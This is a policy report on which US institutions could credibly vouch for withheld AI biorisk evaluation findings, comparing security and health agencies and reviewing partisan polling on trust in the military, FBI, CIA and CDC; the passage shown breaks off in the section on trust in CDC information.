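# Whom Republicans and Democrats Believe on AI and Biological Weapons: Security Agencies Compared with Public Health Agencies

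## What is there to verify about AI and biological weapons, and who vouches for it now?

AI biorisk is the risk that an AI model helps someone make or use a biological weapon. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain published biology, plan laboratory work and suggest why an experiment failed. That help could be useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers. People who study the problem disagree about the size of the uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other available help, such as the internet. In an article summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, Matt Field of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* found that anyone hoping to develop a bioweapon with AI still faces plenty of hurdles. An expert he quoted thought the situation could become much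 riskier within a year unless someone intervened.

Developers try to measure uplift before they release a model. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. In one test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards switched off. Graders gave the internet-only plans about 25% of the available marks on average and the plans written with Claude Opus 4 about 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out dangerous help, and it released the model with stricter protections than any of its earlier models.

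Anthropic kept the plans and the marking scheme private. A good marking scheme for a weapons plan would reveal much of what the plan itself contains. Published test questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. A precise account of what the safeguards catch would help anyone who wants to get around them.

The result is a withheld finding, which is a conclusion that a developer or agency publishes while keeping the evidence secret. Readers of the system card can check that 63 is about two and a half times 25, but little else. They can't tell whether the marking scheme was sensible or whether the better plans would have worked in a laboratory. They might also suspect Anthropic of understating a danger to avoid delaying a product, or of overstating it to make the product look more capable.

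### What an attester adds

An attester is a body that has seen the withheld evidence and tells the public whether the finding holds. It offers a second judgment from people who do not sell the model. The public still does not see the evidence, so it has to assume four things about the attester.

Whoever vouches for the results must have seen the marking scheme, the plans and the full scores, or have run their own tests on the model. A summary chosen by the developer is not enough. They also need the expertise to judge whether a plan in virology makes sense and whether the trial was a fair comparison. An intelligence service may know a great deal about which groups want biological weapons and still be poorly placed to judge either.

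Listeners must believe that the attester is honest enough to have spoken up if the finding had failed. An agency that would endorse the developer's conclusion whatever the evidence adds nothing by endorsing it. Finally, the attester must make the scope of its claim clear. It can vouch for the claim that "the unprotected model improved people's written plans in this trial", which is much narrower than "an attack is likely". An agency that announces only that it has reviewed a model has not vouched for any specific finding.

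Anthropic reported in the system card that the American and British government institutes for AI testing had examined Claude Opus 4 before release, including for biological risk. The card gave none of the institutes' biological results, so the public had only Anthropic's word for the figure of two and a half times.

Anthropic went further with its February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It let SecureBio, a private biosecurity organization, read the unredacted chemical and biological section. SecureBio then published its review and, in a summary carried by Homeland Security News Wire, described it as the first of its kind. This is much closer to attestation, because a named outsider saw what the public could not and reported back. Reviewers can judge whether a report's conclusions follow from the evidence the developer included, but they cannot tell from the report alone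 what the developer left out. Finding that out requires testing the model.

### The testing center in the Commerce Department

In the United States, this job falls first to a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, for now, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of the old one.

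Britain had already made a similar change in February 2025, when its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons. Ministers added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American center has been renamed twice and still covers biology. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST assigns the center to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Because the center is civilian and works with unclassified material, it is free in principle to tell the public what it finds.

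In November and December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both reports included scores on a public set of biology research questions. NIST also drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse, with an appendix on chemical and biological risks. In April 2026, the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and NIST posted the results. In May, the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. These agreements, like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic already had, are voluntary.

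In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same sources said the White House had made the center take down its announcement of the May agreements. The center kept its access and continued testing internally.

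The silence has not been complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after officials had reportedly given the instruction. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that tests whether models recognize and refuse harmful chemistry requests while still helping with legitimate ones. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, called it the first benchmark to come out of Scale's research agreement with the center, whose staff and other government experts helped choose its scope and types of question. On 24 November the center published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. An agreed method would let outsiders judge trials like Anthropic's against something other than the developer's own standards. But none of this work is a public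 finding about the biological help that a leading American model gives.

The center's position has also weakened in other ways. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report in The Information of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser.

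Critics of this move told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right. A bigger budget would improve the center's testing, but only the critics' worry concerns its honesty. If the center needs a political official's agreement to publish unwelcome results, the public has less reason to believe the welcome ones.

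### Security agencies and health agencies

The rest of the government's work on AI biorisk is less well documented in public. NIST says that CAISI coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community. The list is open-ended, so an agency that isn't on it may still be involved.

The Energy Department has the longest experience with secret weapons testing. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and in August 2025 Anthropic described a filter they had built together to catch worrying nuclear questions. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is part of the same agency, announced a biology project with OpenAI in July 2024 to study how a model helps people with harmless laboratory tasks. These partnerships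 show that the department can get access to models and has the scientists to study them. But the public learns at most the conclusion of a classified test.

Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats contains analysis and recommendations but no performance results for any named model. The FBI investigates suspected biological attacks, so it can claim to know about attackers. NIST does not list the FBI separately among the center's partners, but it does list the intelligence community, to which the FBI belongs.

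Among the intelligence agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) has the most formal role, but it covers cyber risks rather than biological weapons. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the NSA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of commercial models, as SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) describes. The agency's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, after consulting other security officials, and developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not list the public among the recipients.

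Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's existing tests, including those for biosecurity, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. That would bring the biological work closer to the security agencies without giving them a mandate covering biology. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times expected the public to hear less if security agencies took more control. A White House memorandum on national security from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out CAISI.

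The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department jointly oversee laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews vaccines and treatments. Neither job involves finding out whether a chatbot helps people build weapons. Both the CDC and the FDA are part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). When the Commerce Department formed an interagency task force on testing AI for national-security risks in November 2024, its first members included the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of HHS, but NIST's current list of partners does not mention HHS.

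HHS has a large role in biosecurity more broadly. In 2026 it released a government-wide policy on high-risk biological research, which covers laboratory work and requires researchers, institutions and agencies to identify and manage the most dangerous experiments before they receive federal money. Congress still treats NIH as relevant to biosecurity. On 9 September 2026, two Republican committee leaders in the House wrote to the heads of the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation to ask how they guard against biosecurity risks. National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026) reports that the Republicans raised the convergence of biotechnology and AI. The letter does not show that any of the three agencies tests AI models.

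The health agencies employ biologists but have very little public role in testing AI. The security agencies have a growing role in AI, but it centers on cyberattacks. Neither group regularly tells the public whether an AI developer's findings about biological risk are correct.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn of 2026 the administration turned to private auditors. On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no legal duty, but Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding".

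The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, in named areas that include biosecurity, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and a board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* both describe these layers. *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

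The external auditor does not fill the missing role of attester. It judges whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, not how much uplift the model would give without them. It reports to the company's own board, whereas an attester has to tell the public. AI companies can also limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them, as the Associated Press noted in the Broadband Breakfast article. When that article was published, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

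A proposal from the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, would tighten this arrangement. The government would license private technical auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards in leading models. It would also define the safety outcomes, with technical standards from NIST or CAISI. The auditors would then have to follow a public standard, but the public would learn the results only if someone published them.

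On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal policy on AI. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. None of the four comes from a health agency, although TechRadar lists biosecurity in the force's remit. The force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

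Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had told CNBC a few days earlier that "super intelligence is a national security issue", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that such appointments push model safety towards executive discretion and secrecy. His complaint concerns who gets to see the evidence and does not address whether calling AI a national security issue persuades anyone.

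### What the polls measure

Pollsters have not followed any of this closely. They ask about large, familiar institutions such as the FBI or the CDC, and newspapers often report the answers to several different kinds of questions as "trust".

| Measure | Who asks | The question, in short | Answers that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job rating | Gallup | What kind of job is the agency doing: excellent, good, only fair or poor? | Excellent or good |
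| Favorability | Pew Research Center | Do you have a favorable or an unfavorable opinion of the agency? | Favorable |
| Confidence in an institution | Gallup | How much confidence do you have in it: a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little? | A great deal or quite a lot |
| Trust in an agency's information | KFF, a health-policy research organization | How much do you trust the agency to provide reliable information, for example about vaccines? | A great deal or a fair amount |

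These percentages are not interchangeable, and comparisons over time are safe only when they use the same question from the same pollster. Someone who rates the CDC's work "only fair" counts against it in Gallup's job rating but might still tell Pew that she has a favorable opinion of the agency. Pew lets people say that they are not sure, so a little-known agency can have a low favorability even if few people view it unfavorably. Pew also asks how much confidence people have that groups such as scientists and the military act in the public's interest. It counts "a fair amount" as confidence, while Gallup does not count its nearest answer, "some".

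How a poll treats independents also affects its party figures. Many Americans call themselves independent but, when pressed, say they lean toward a party. Pew's agency figures and Gallup's job ratings count these leaners with that party, while Gallup usually reports confidence in institutions separately for Republicans, Democrats and independents. Suppose that 80% of a party's own identifiers and 60% of its leaners like an agency, and that there are two identifiers for every leaner. The party's figure is 80% without the leaners and about 73% with them.

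The partisan gap is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage on the same question. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans like an agency, the gap is +30 points. If the figures later become 45% and 60%, the gap is −15 points. This change of sign is a partisan flip, meaning that the other party now rates the agency higher.

Of the four measures, trust in an agency's information is closest to the trust an attester needs, because it measures whether people believe what the agency says, though usually about vaccines or health advice. A job rating reflects much besides truthfulness, such as whether the respondent likes the agency's policies or the president who appointed its head. None of the four questions is about a withheld finding, so the answers don't show whether a Republican who rates the FBI highly, or a Democrat who trusts the CDC on vaccines, would believe that agency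 about a trial he cannot see.

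## How do Republicans and Democrats rate the military, the FBI and the intelligence agencies?

In the latest polls that report results by party, Republicans think better of the military, the FBI and the CIA than Democrats do. Republicans have had more confidence in the military for nearly as long as Gallup has asked about it. Democrats had the better opinion of the FBI for years, until this reversed in 2025. Each party's opinion of the intelligence agencies has shifted back and forth as the presidency changed parties. About a fifth of the public has no opinion of these agencies or knows too little to form one.

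### The military

In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a poll of 1,001 adults, 61% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. Only small business rated higher among the 17 institutions. Confidence in the military was 88% among Republicans, 61% among independents and 42% among Democrats, a partisan gap of 46 points. Independents include people who lean toward a party. Only the presidency had a wider partisan gap, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*.

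More Democrats answered "some" (34%) than chose "very little" or volunteered "none" (24%). Among Republicans, 59% chose the top answer and almost nobody chose "very little".

The military was less popular when Gallup began asking in the 1970s. Younis reports in *Confidence in U.S. Military Lowest in Over Two Decades* that confidence was between 50% and 58% from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Confidence reached a record 85% in 1991, after the Gulf War, and jumped again after the 11 September attacks, from 66% in June 2001 to 79% a year later. It stayed above 70% for most of the next two decades. Republicans were the most confident group through nearly all of this history.

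The Republican lead has varied a great deal, though. Between 2020 and 2023, confidence fell from 91% to 68% among Republicans and from 68% to 55% among independents. Democrats gained some confidence after Joe Biden became president but had lost it again by 2023. Their confidence that year was still between that of independents and Republicans, so the Republican lead over them was at most 13 points.

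Between June 2024 and June 2025, as Trump returned to office, Republican confidence rose by 18 points and Democratic confidence fell by 21, according to Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*. The gap between the parties moved by 39 points, but the national total only went from 61% to 62%.

Younis mentions the withdrawal from Afghanistan as background to the decline after 2021. The dates partly fit, since Gallup's total dropped from 69% in June 2021 to 64% in June 2022 and Kabul fell between the two polls. But confidence had already slipped from 72% in 2020. Gallup does not ask people for their reasons, so its figures cannot show that the withdrawal caused the drop or that Trump's return caused the swing that followed it.

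The Ronald Reagan Institute's yearly survey compares the parties by the share with "a great deal" of trust and confidence in the military, a higher bar than Gallup's. The *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) shows that the Republican share fell from 87% in 2018 to 48% in 2023, two points above the public as a whole, and then recovered to 67% in 2025. The Democratic share fell from 59% in 2018 to 33% in 2025. Rachel Hoff, who co-wrote the survey, noted that the overall share had hardly changed in the past year, which she described in *Americans’ Confidence in Military Lowest Since 2018 As Support Grows For NATO* (2025) as "sort of masking some partisan division".

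In the newest edition, from November 2026, only 41% of adults had a great deal of confidence in the military, the lowest share since the survey began, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). The share was 58% among Republicans and 30% among Democrats. The gap between the parties had narrowed from 34 to 28 points because Republicans had lost more confidence than Democrats.

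RealClearPolitics connects the drop in confidence with the war in Iran. In the same survey, 54% of adults, and 56% of Republicans who do not consider themselves "MAGA", said that the president's performance as commander in chief had lowered their confidence in the military. These answers are direct but weak evidence of a cause, because the question appears to offer a ready-made reason that anyone who dislikes the president can accept. In addition, Gallup's June poll, taken more than three months after the first American strikes on Iran, found overall confidence only one point lower than a year earlier.

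Hoff had given a broader explanation in Fox News' *Americans want stronger US leadership abroad despite doubts about military readiness* (2025), where she said that people attribute the long decline to "the politicization of the military". Her 2025 survey included a closely related question, which is more useful than general confidence for judging a possible attester, because an attester has to be willing to contradict the government. Only 38% had a great deal of confidence in the military's ability to act in a professional and nonpolitical manner, compared with 54% for its ability to keep the country safe. Another 32% had little or not much confidence that it would act nonpolitically. Some people who trust the military to defend them evidently doubt that it can stay out of politics.

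### The Defense Department and the people who serve

In Gallup's polls, recent ratings of the Defense Department have followed a different pattern from ratings of "the military". In September 2025, 74% of Republicans and Republican leaners said the department was doing an excellent or good job, according to Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025). The figure was 48 points lower among Democrats, or about 26%. A year earlier, no federal agency in the poll had a positive rating from a majority of Republicans.

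Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025) reports that the department's rating rose 38 points among Republicans and fell 39 among Democrats. These changes imply that about 36% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats rated it positively in 2024. The article garbles some of the poll's numbers and elsewhere gives a Republican gain of only nine points. But the larger changes fit the 50% that Gallup (2024) found among all adults, while a nine-point gain would put Republicans at 65% in 2024, which contradicts Gallup's statement about that year. If the larger changes are right, Democrats went from rating the department about 29 points higher than Republicans did to about 48 points lower in twelve months. Gallup's confidence series for the military shows no partisan reversal that large.

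One likely reason for the difference is that a job rating also reflects opinions of the administration's policies. Gallup noted that the Trump administration was using the military against illegal immigration and crime at the time. In the Reagan Institute's survey a few weeks later, 85% of Republicans but only 28% of Democrats approved of directing the National Guard to support local police. A Democrat who dislikes those deployments may well rate the department's work "poor" but could still believe its scientists about a laboratory test.

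In the latest job ratings, from September 2026, the Defense, State and Justice Departments were all at new lows (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*). Morgan Chalfant of Semafor emphasized the decline among Republicans in *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (2026). If Republican ratings of the Defense Department also fell, the 48-point gap may have narrowed, because Democratic ratings were already so low in 2025 that they had less room to fall.

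Veterans divide the parties less than the military does. Gallup's June 2026 poll also asked about confidence in veterans, using the same scale. Maese (2026) reports in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* that 84% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them. The gap is −23 points, half the gap for the military. It is smaller mainly because the share of Democrats with this much confidence was 19 points higher for veterans than for the military. The Republican share was four points lower.

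In a separate web survey that month, 91% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats said they would trust someone with military experience at least "a fair amount" to perform well in elected office. The Democratic figure is far above the 42% for the military, but the two are not on the same scale. Of all adults, 57% chose "a fair amount" and only 20% chose "a great deal". The figures for veterans are a fairer comparison.

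Maese also cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of Americans said that veterans put the country's interests ahead of their personal or partisan ones, which is close to the independence an attester needs. But an official who spoke for the Pentagon would answer to a defense secretary, unlike veterans as a group.

### The FBI

Democrats viewed the FBI more favorably than Republicans did throughout Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, as far as Pew's published figures show. The earliest figures here are from a February 2018 survey, Pew Research Center's *Majorities Express Favorable Opinions of Several Federal Agencies, Including the FBI*, and the latest are from Pew Research Center (2026).

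| Pew survey | Republicans favorable | Democrats favorable | Partisan gap | All adults favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 55% | 78% | +23 | 66% |
| 2023 | 38% | 65% | +27 | 52% |
| 2024 | 37% | 66% | +29 | 51% |
| August 2025 | 54% | 45% | −9 | 48% |
| September–October 2026 | 62% | 38% | −24 | 48% |

The 23-point gap in 2018 was the widest Pew had recorded by then. It had opened quickly, since 65% of Republicans still had a favorable view of the FBI in early 2017 and Democratic opinion had changed little in recent years. Pew's report does not show which party viewed the FBI more favorably in its earliest polls, so it is unclear from the report whether the 2025 flip restored an earlier Republican lead.

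The 2018 figures came during the investigation into Russia's interference in the 2016 election and possible links with Trump's campaign. Trump attacked the FBI over the investigation, and some of his supporters came to see the bureau as part of a hostile "deep state". Over the same year, the share of Republicans with a favorable view of the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, rose from 47% to 57%. This makes it more plausible that Republicans were reacting to something specific to the FBI and not to federal law enforcement as a whole. But Pew did not ask people why they had changed their minds, and the Russia investigation was only one of several news stories about the bureau.

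Republican favorability was 17 points lower by 2023. Pew's published figures have a five-year gap, so they can't show when most of that fall took place. The FBI's search of Trump's Florida home for classified documents in August 2022 is an obvious possible cause, but this can't be confirmed without polls taken shortly before and after. Democratic favorability also fell, by 13 points, and the search is unlikely to explain that.

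Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (2025) recorded the first Republican lead in these figures in August 2025. Trump had returned to the White House in January, and his choice for FBI director, Kash Patel, had taken over in February. Republican favorability toward the bureau had risen by 17 points since the 2024 survey, and Democratic favorability had fallen by 21. A year after the 2025 survey, Republican favorability had risen another 8 points and Democratic favorability had fallen another 7, so the change was more than a brief reaction to the inauguration.

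Overall favorability fell only slightly between 2024 and 2026, from 51% to 48%. Over the same period, the share of Democrats with an unfavorable view rose from 17% to 47%, while the share of Republicans with an unfavorable view fell from 50% to 25%.

Gallup offers another possible explanation for the Republican recovery. In its September 2025 poll, 51% of Republicans rated the FBI's work positively, and Gallup noted that the bureau had been involved in catching the man who killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September, during the polling. The arrest may have raised that figure, but it cannot explain Pew's 54%, because Pew finished interviewing a month before the killing.

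The two polls, taken only weeks apart, also differ sharply on Democrats. Gallup's 28-point gap implies that about 23% of Democrats thought the FBI was doing an excellent or good job, while 45% told Pew they had a favorable view of it. Republicans' answers were nearly the same in both polls. Many Democrats seem to have kept some regard for the bureau while disapproving of what it was doing under its new leadership, although differences between the polls' samples may explain part of the contrast. The distinction could be important for an attester, because someone who dislikes the bureau's current priorities but respects its agents might still listen to them.

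The partisan gap has also reversed for the Department of Homeland Security, and the split is wider. In 2024, Pew found Democrats 16 points more likely than Republicans to view the department favorably. In 2026, 70% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats viewed it favorably, a 48-point gap in the other direction.

### The CIA and the wider intelligence community

Pollsters ask about the intelligence agencies less often, and the results are harder to compare. In 2018 Pew found that 64% of adults had a favorable view of the CIA, and that opinion had changed little recently in either party. This stability is surprising compared with the FBI's figures from the same survey, because Trump was attacking both agencies. In July 2019, *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Busby and Burns 2019) reported that most Americans, including Republicans, still supported the intelligence agencies even though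 Trump had rejected their judgment on Russian interference and accused them of spying on his campaign.

Gallup's job rating of the CIA has since dropped steeply, from 46% in Gallup (2023) to 40% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Gallup's 2025 article does not give the CIA's ratings by party, but its other results show the direction of the party gap and its maximum size. According to the article, Republicans rated ten agencies much more positively than Democrats did. The CIA must be one of the ten, because Democrats rated every agency outside that group as high or higher. The article also lists the six widest gaps in favor of Republicans, the smallest of which is 21 points for the Secret Service, and the CIA is not among them. Republicans therefore rated the CIA higher than Democrats did, by no more than 21 points.

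Democrats probably rated the CIA higher than Republicans did in 2024. Newsmax reports that Democrats' positive ratings of the agency fell by 34 points between 2024 and 2025, more than three times the fall among all adults. Democrats must therefore have been well above the national 40% in 2024, and Republican ratings must have risen as Democratic ratings fell. A Democratic lead in 2024 would also fit the general pattern under Biden. In Gallup's *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023), Democrats rated 15 of 16 agencies higher than Republicans did. Gallup's October 2026 article is about Cabinet departments, so it does not update the CIA's figure.

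The University of Texas at Austin has a longer record of surveys on the whole intelligence community, each of about a thousand people and published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Nguyen and Busby) reports that 62% of adults in 2024 considered the agencies necessary and vital to protecting the nation. Under Biden, the share ranged from 69% to 73% among Democrats and from 51% to 67% among Republicans. Only 9% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats called the agencies a threat to civil liberties, compared with 18% of independents.

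The parties switched places most clearly on whether the intelligence community was effective in helping the president develop sound foreign policies. In 2020, the final year of Trump's first presidency, 79% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats said that it was. In 2024, under Biden, 54% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats said so. Slick and his colleagues suspect that people were judging the president, since they could hardly see how well the agencies advised him. The question's wording encourages this, because anyone who thought Biden's foreign policy was unsound would find it odd to say that the agencies had helped him develop a sound one.

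Each year since 2017, between 20% and 24% of survey respondents have had no opinion of the intelligence community or have lacked the information to form one. In 2024, this was true of 28% of women and 15% of men. For news about intelligence, 40% relied mainly on traditional media and 25% on social media. Only 18% relied mainly on official websites, testimony and public statements, so most people would hear an agency's judgment of an AI model secondhand.

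People also disagreed about who should have the main responsibility for overseeing the agencies. About the same share chose Congress (22%) as chose the agencies' own directors (21%), while 28% chose the National Security Council, which works for the president. An intelligence agency that vouched for a withheld finding therefore could not cite an overseer that most people would choose.

In 2024, majorities of both parties agreed that the agencies could share more information with the public without becoming less effective (67% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 65% of respondents overall). The parties had differed more on this two years earlier. Majorities of both might therefore be impatient with an agency that announced a conclusion about AI biorisk but said it could not explain further, even if they liked the agency.

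All of these party figures predate Trump's second term. Busby, Nguyen and Slick (2026) called the partisanship "increasingly entrenched" in *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)*, but they had not yet published their summer 2025 survey results, which will show whether the parties switched positions again. Gallup's CIA rating suggests they did.

### Where the parties disagree least

The best comparison comes from September 2025, when Gallup asked the same job-rating question about the Defense Department, the FBI and the CIA in one poll. Republicans rated all three higher than Democrats did, by 48 points for the Defense Department, 28 for the FBI and at most 21 for the CIA. Of the three, Pew's 2026 list includes only the FBI, and Gallup's confidence question covers only the military.

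The CIA divides the parties least, but it also has the lowest overall rating of the three agencies. Only 30% of adults thought it was doing a good job, compared with 48% for the Defense Department. The partisan gap is narrow mostly because few people in either party thought the CIA was doing a good job.

The parties agreed more closely, and gave much higher ratings, when the University of Texas asked about a specific task. In 2024, 83% of adults considered the intelligence agencies effective at preventing terrorist attacks on the United States, with similar results in both parties. But that rating is about finding and stopping attackers, and anyone vouching for claims about AI biorisk must also be believed about what an AI model can do. 65% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans called the agencies effective at respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, which depends more on restraint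 than on skill.

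## How do they rate the CDC, the FDA and scientists?

Republicans lost trust in the CDC during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Democrats lost trust in it after Trump returned to office in 2025. Polls from 2026 differ on which party now trusts the agency more. Opinion of scientists in general has changed much less since 2025, and Democrats still trust them more than Republicans do.

### The CDC's job ratings

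Gallup asked about the CDC six times between 2003 and 2019, and in five of those polls at least 60% of adults said the agency was doing an excellent or good job. The exception was November 2014, during the Ebola outbreak, when 50% said so. Three years later the share had risen to 66%.

The pandemic had a larger and longer effect. The CDC's rating fell from 64% in April 2019 to 40% in September 2021, according to Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021). Gallup noted that the agency had been criticized for changing its advice, particularly about face masks. Most of the drop came from Republicans. Among Republicans and independents who lean Republican, the rating fell from 70% to 16%, according to *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). Gallup's 2021 article, which excludes leaners, shows almost the same fall, from 71% to 14%. The rating fell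 from 64% to 36% among independents and rose from 61% to 72% among Democrats.

In 2019, under Trump, Republicans rated the CDC ten points higher than Democrats did, but in 2021, under Biden, Democrats rated it 58 points higher than Republicans did.

The national figure then stayed at 40% or 41% through September 2024. The parties were still far apart in that month's poll, the last before Trump's return, with 65% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans rating the CDC's work positively. Those figures include independents who lean toward a party. The detailed tables in Gallup (2024), which leave leaners out, show that 60% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats called the CDC's work "poor".

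Democrats' rating of the CDC fell next. By September 2025 it had dropped 31 points to 34%, while Republicans' rating had risen to 29%, according to Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025). In September 2026, 20% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans rated the agency positively. In two years, the Democratic rating had gone from 46 points above the Republican rating to 12 points below it. Overall, 26% of adults rated the CDC positively, the lowest share in Gallup's series, and a record 44% called its work poor.

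Republicans' ratings have recovered less than a third of their drop between 2019 and 2021. Democrats' ratings are 41 points lower than in 2019, when Trump was also president, so dislike of the president can't fully explain their drop.

In Trump's second term, unlike his first, the health secretary is Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, who took office on 13 February 2025. *Trump promised RFK Jr. would ‘restore faith in American health care.’* (Tirrell, 2026) describes what followed. The government fired thousands of health employees the next day, and in June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel. In August the administration fired the CDC's director after less than a month in the job. In January 2026 the CDC announced a childhood vaccine schedule that, together with changes from the previous October, cut the number of diseases targeted for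 routine vaccination from 17 to 11.

HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon instead blamed the Biden administration, telling CNN that it had squandered trust by giving inconsistent guidance and asking people to trust experts without showing them the evidence. This reasonably describes what many Republicans disliked, but it does not explain why Democrats, who gave the CDC good ratings throughout Biden's presidency, stopped doing so within months of his leaving.

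The staff losses also affect the CDC's ability to serve as an attester, whatever people think of it. Caitlin Rivers of Johns Hopkins University told CNN she worried that "entire domains of knowledge" were no longer well represented at the agency. She gave the examples of pneumonic plague and hemorrhagic fever viruses, which local health departments rarely see and turn to the CDC for help with. Both also come up often in biological-weapons planning.

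### Trust in the CDC's information

Early in the pandemic, 85% of adults trusted the CDC's information, according to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025). In KFF's later polls, the figure was 57% in July 2025 and 47% in January 2026. The subject of the question also changed, from the new coronavirus to COVID-19 vaccines and then to vaccines in general. Some of the decline may reflect that change, because people can trust an agency's count of infections and still doubt its advice on a vaccine.

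As in Gallup's ratings, Republicans lost trust first, and they account for most of the decline up to 2025. In September 2023, 88% of Democrats trusted the CDC's vaccine information. That share fell to 70% in April 2025, as CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls* reports, then to 64% in September and 55% in January 2026. Republican trust rose by about ten points between 2023 and April 2025. In January 2026 it was 43%, about the same as in September 2025.

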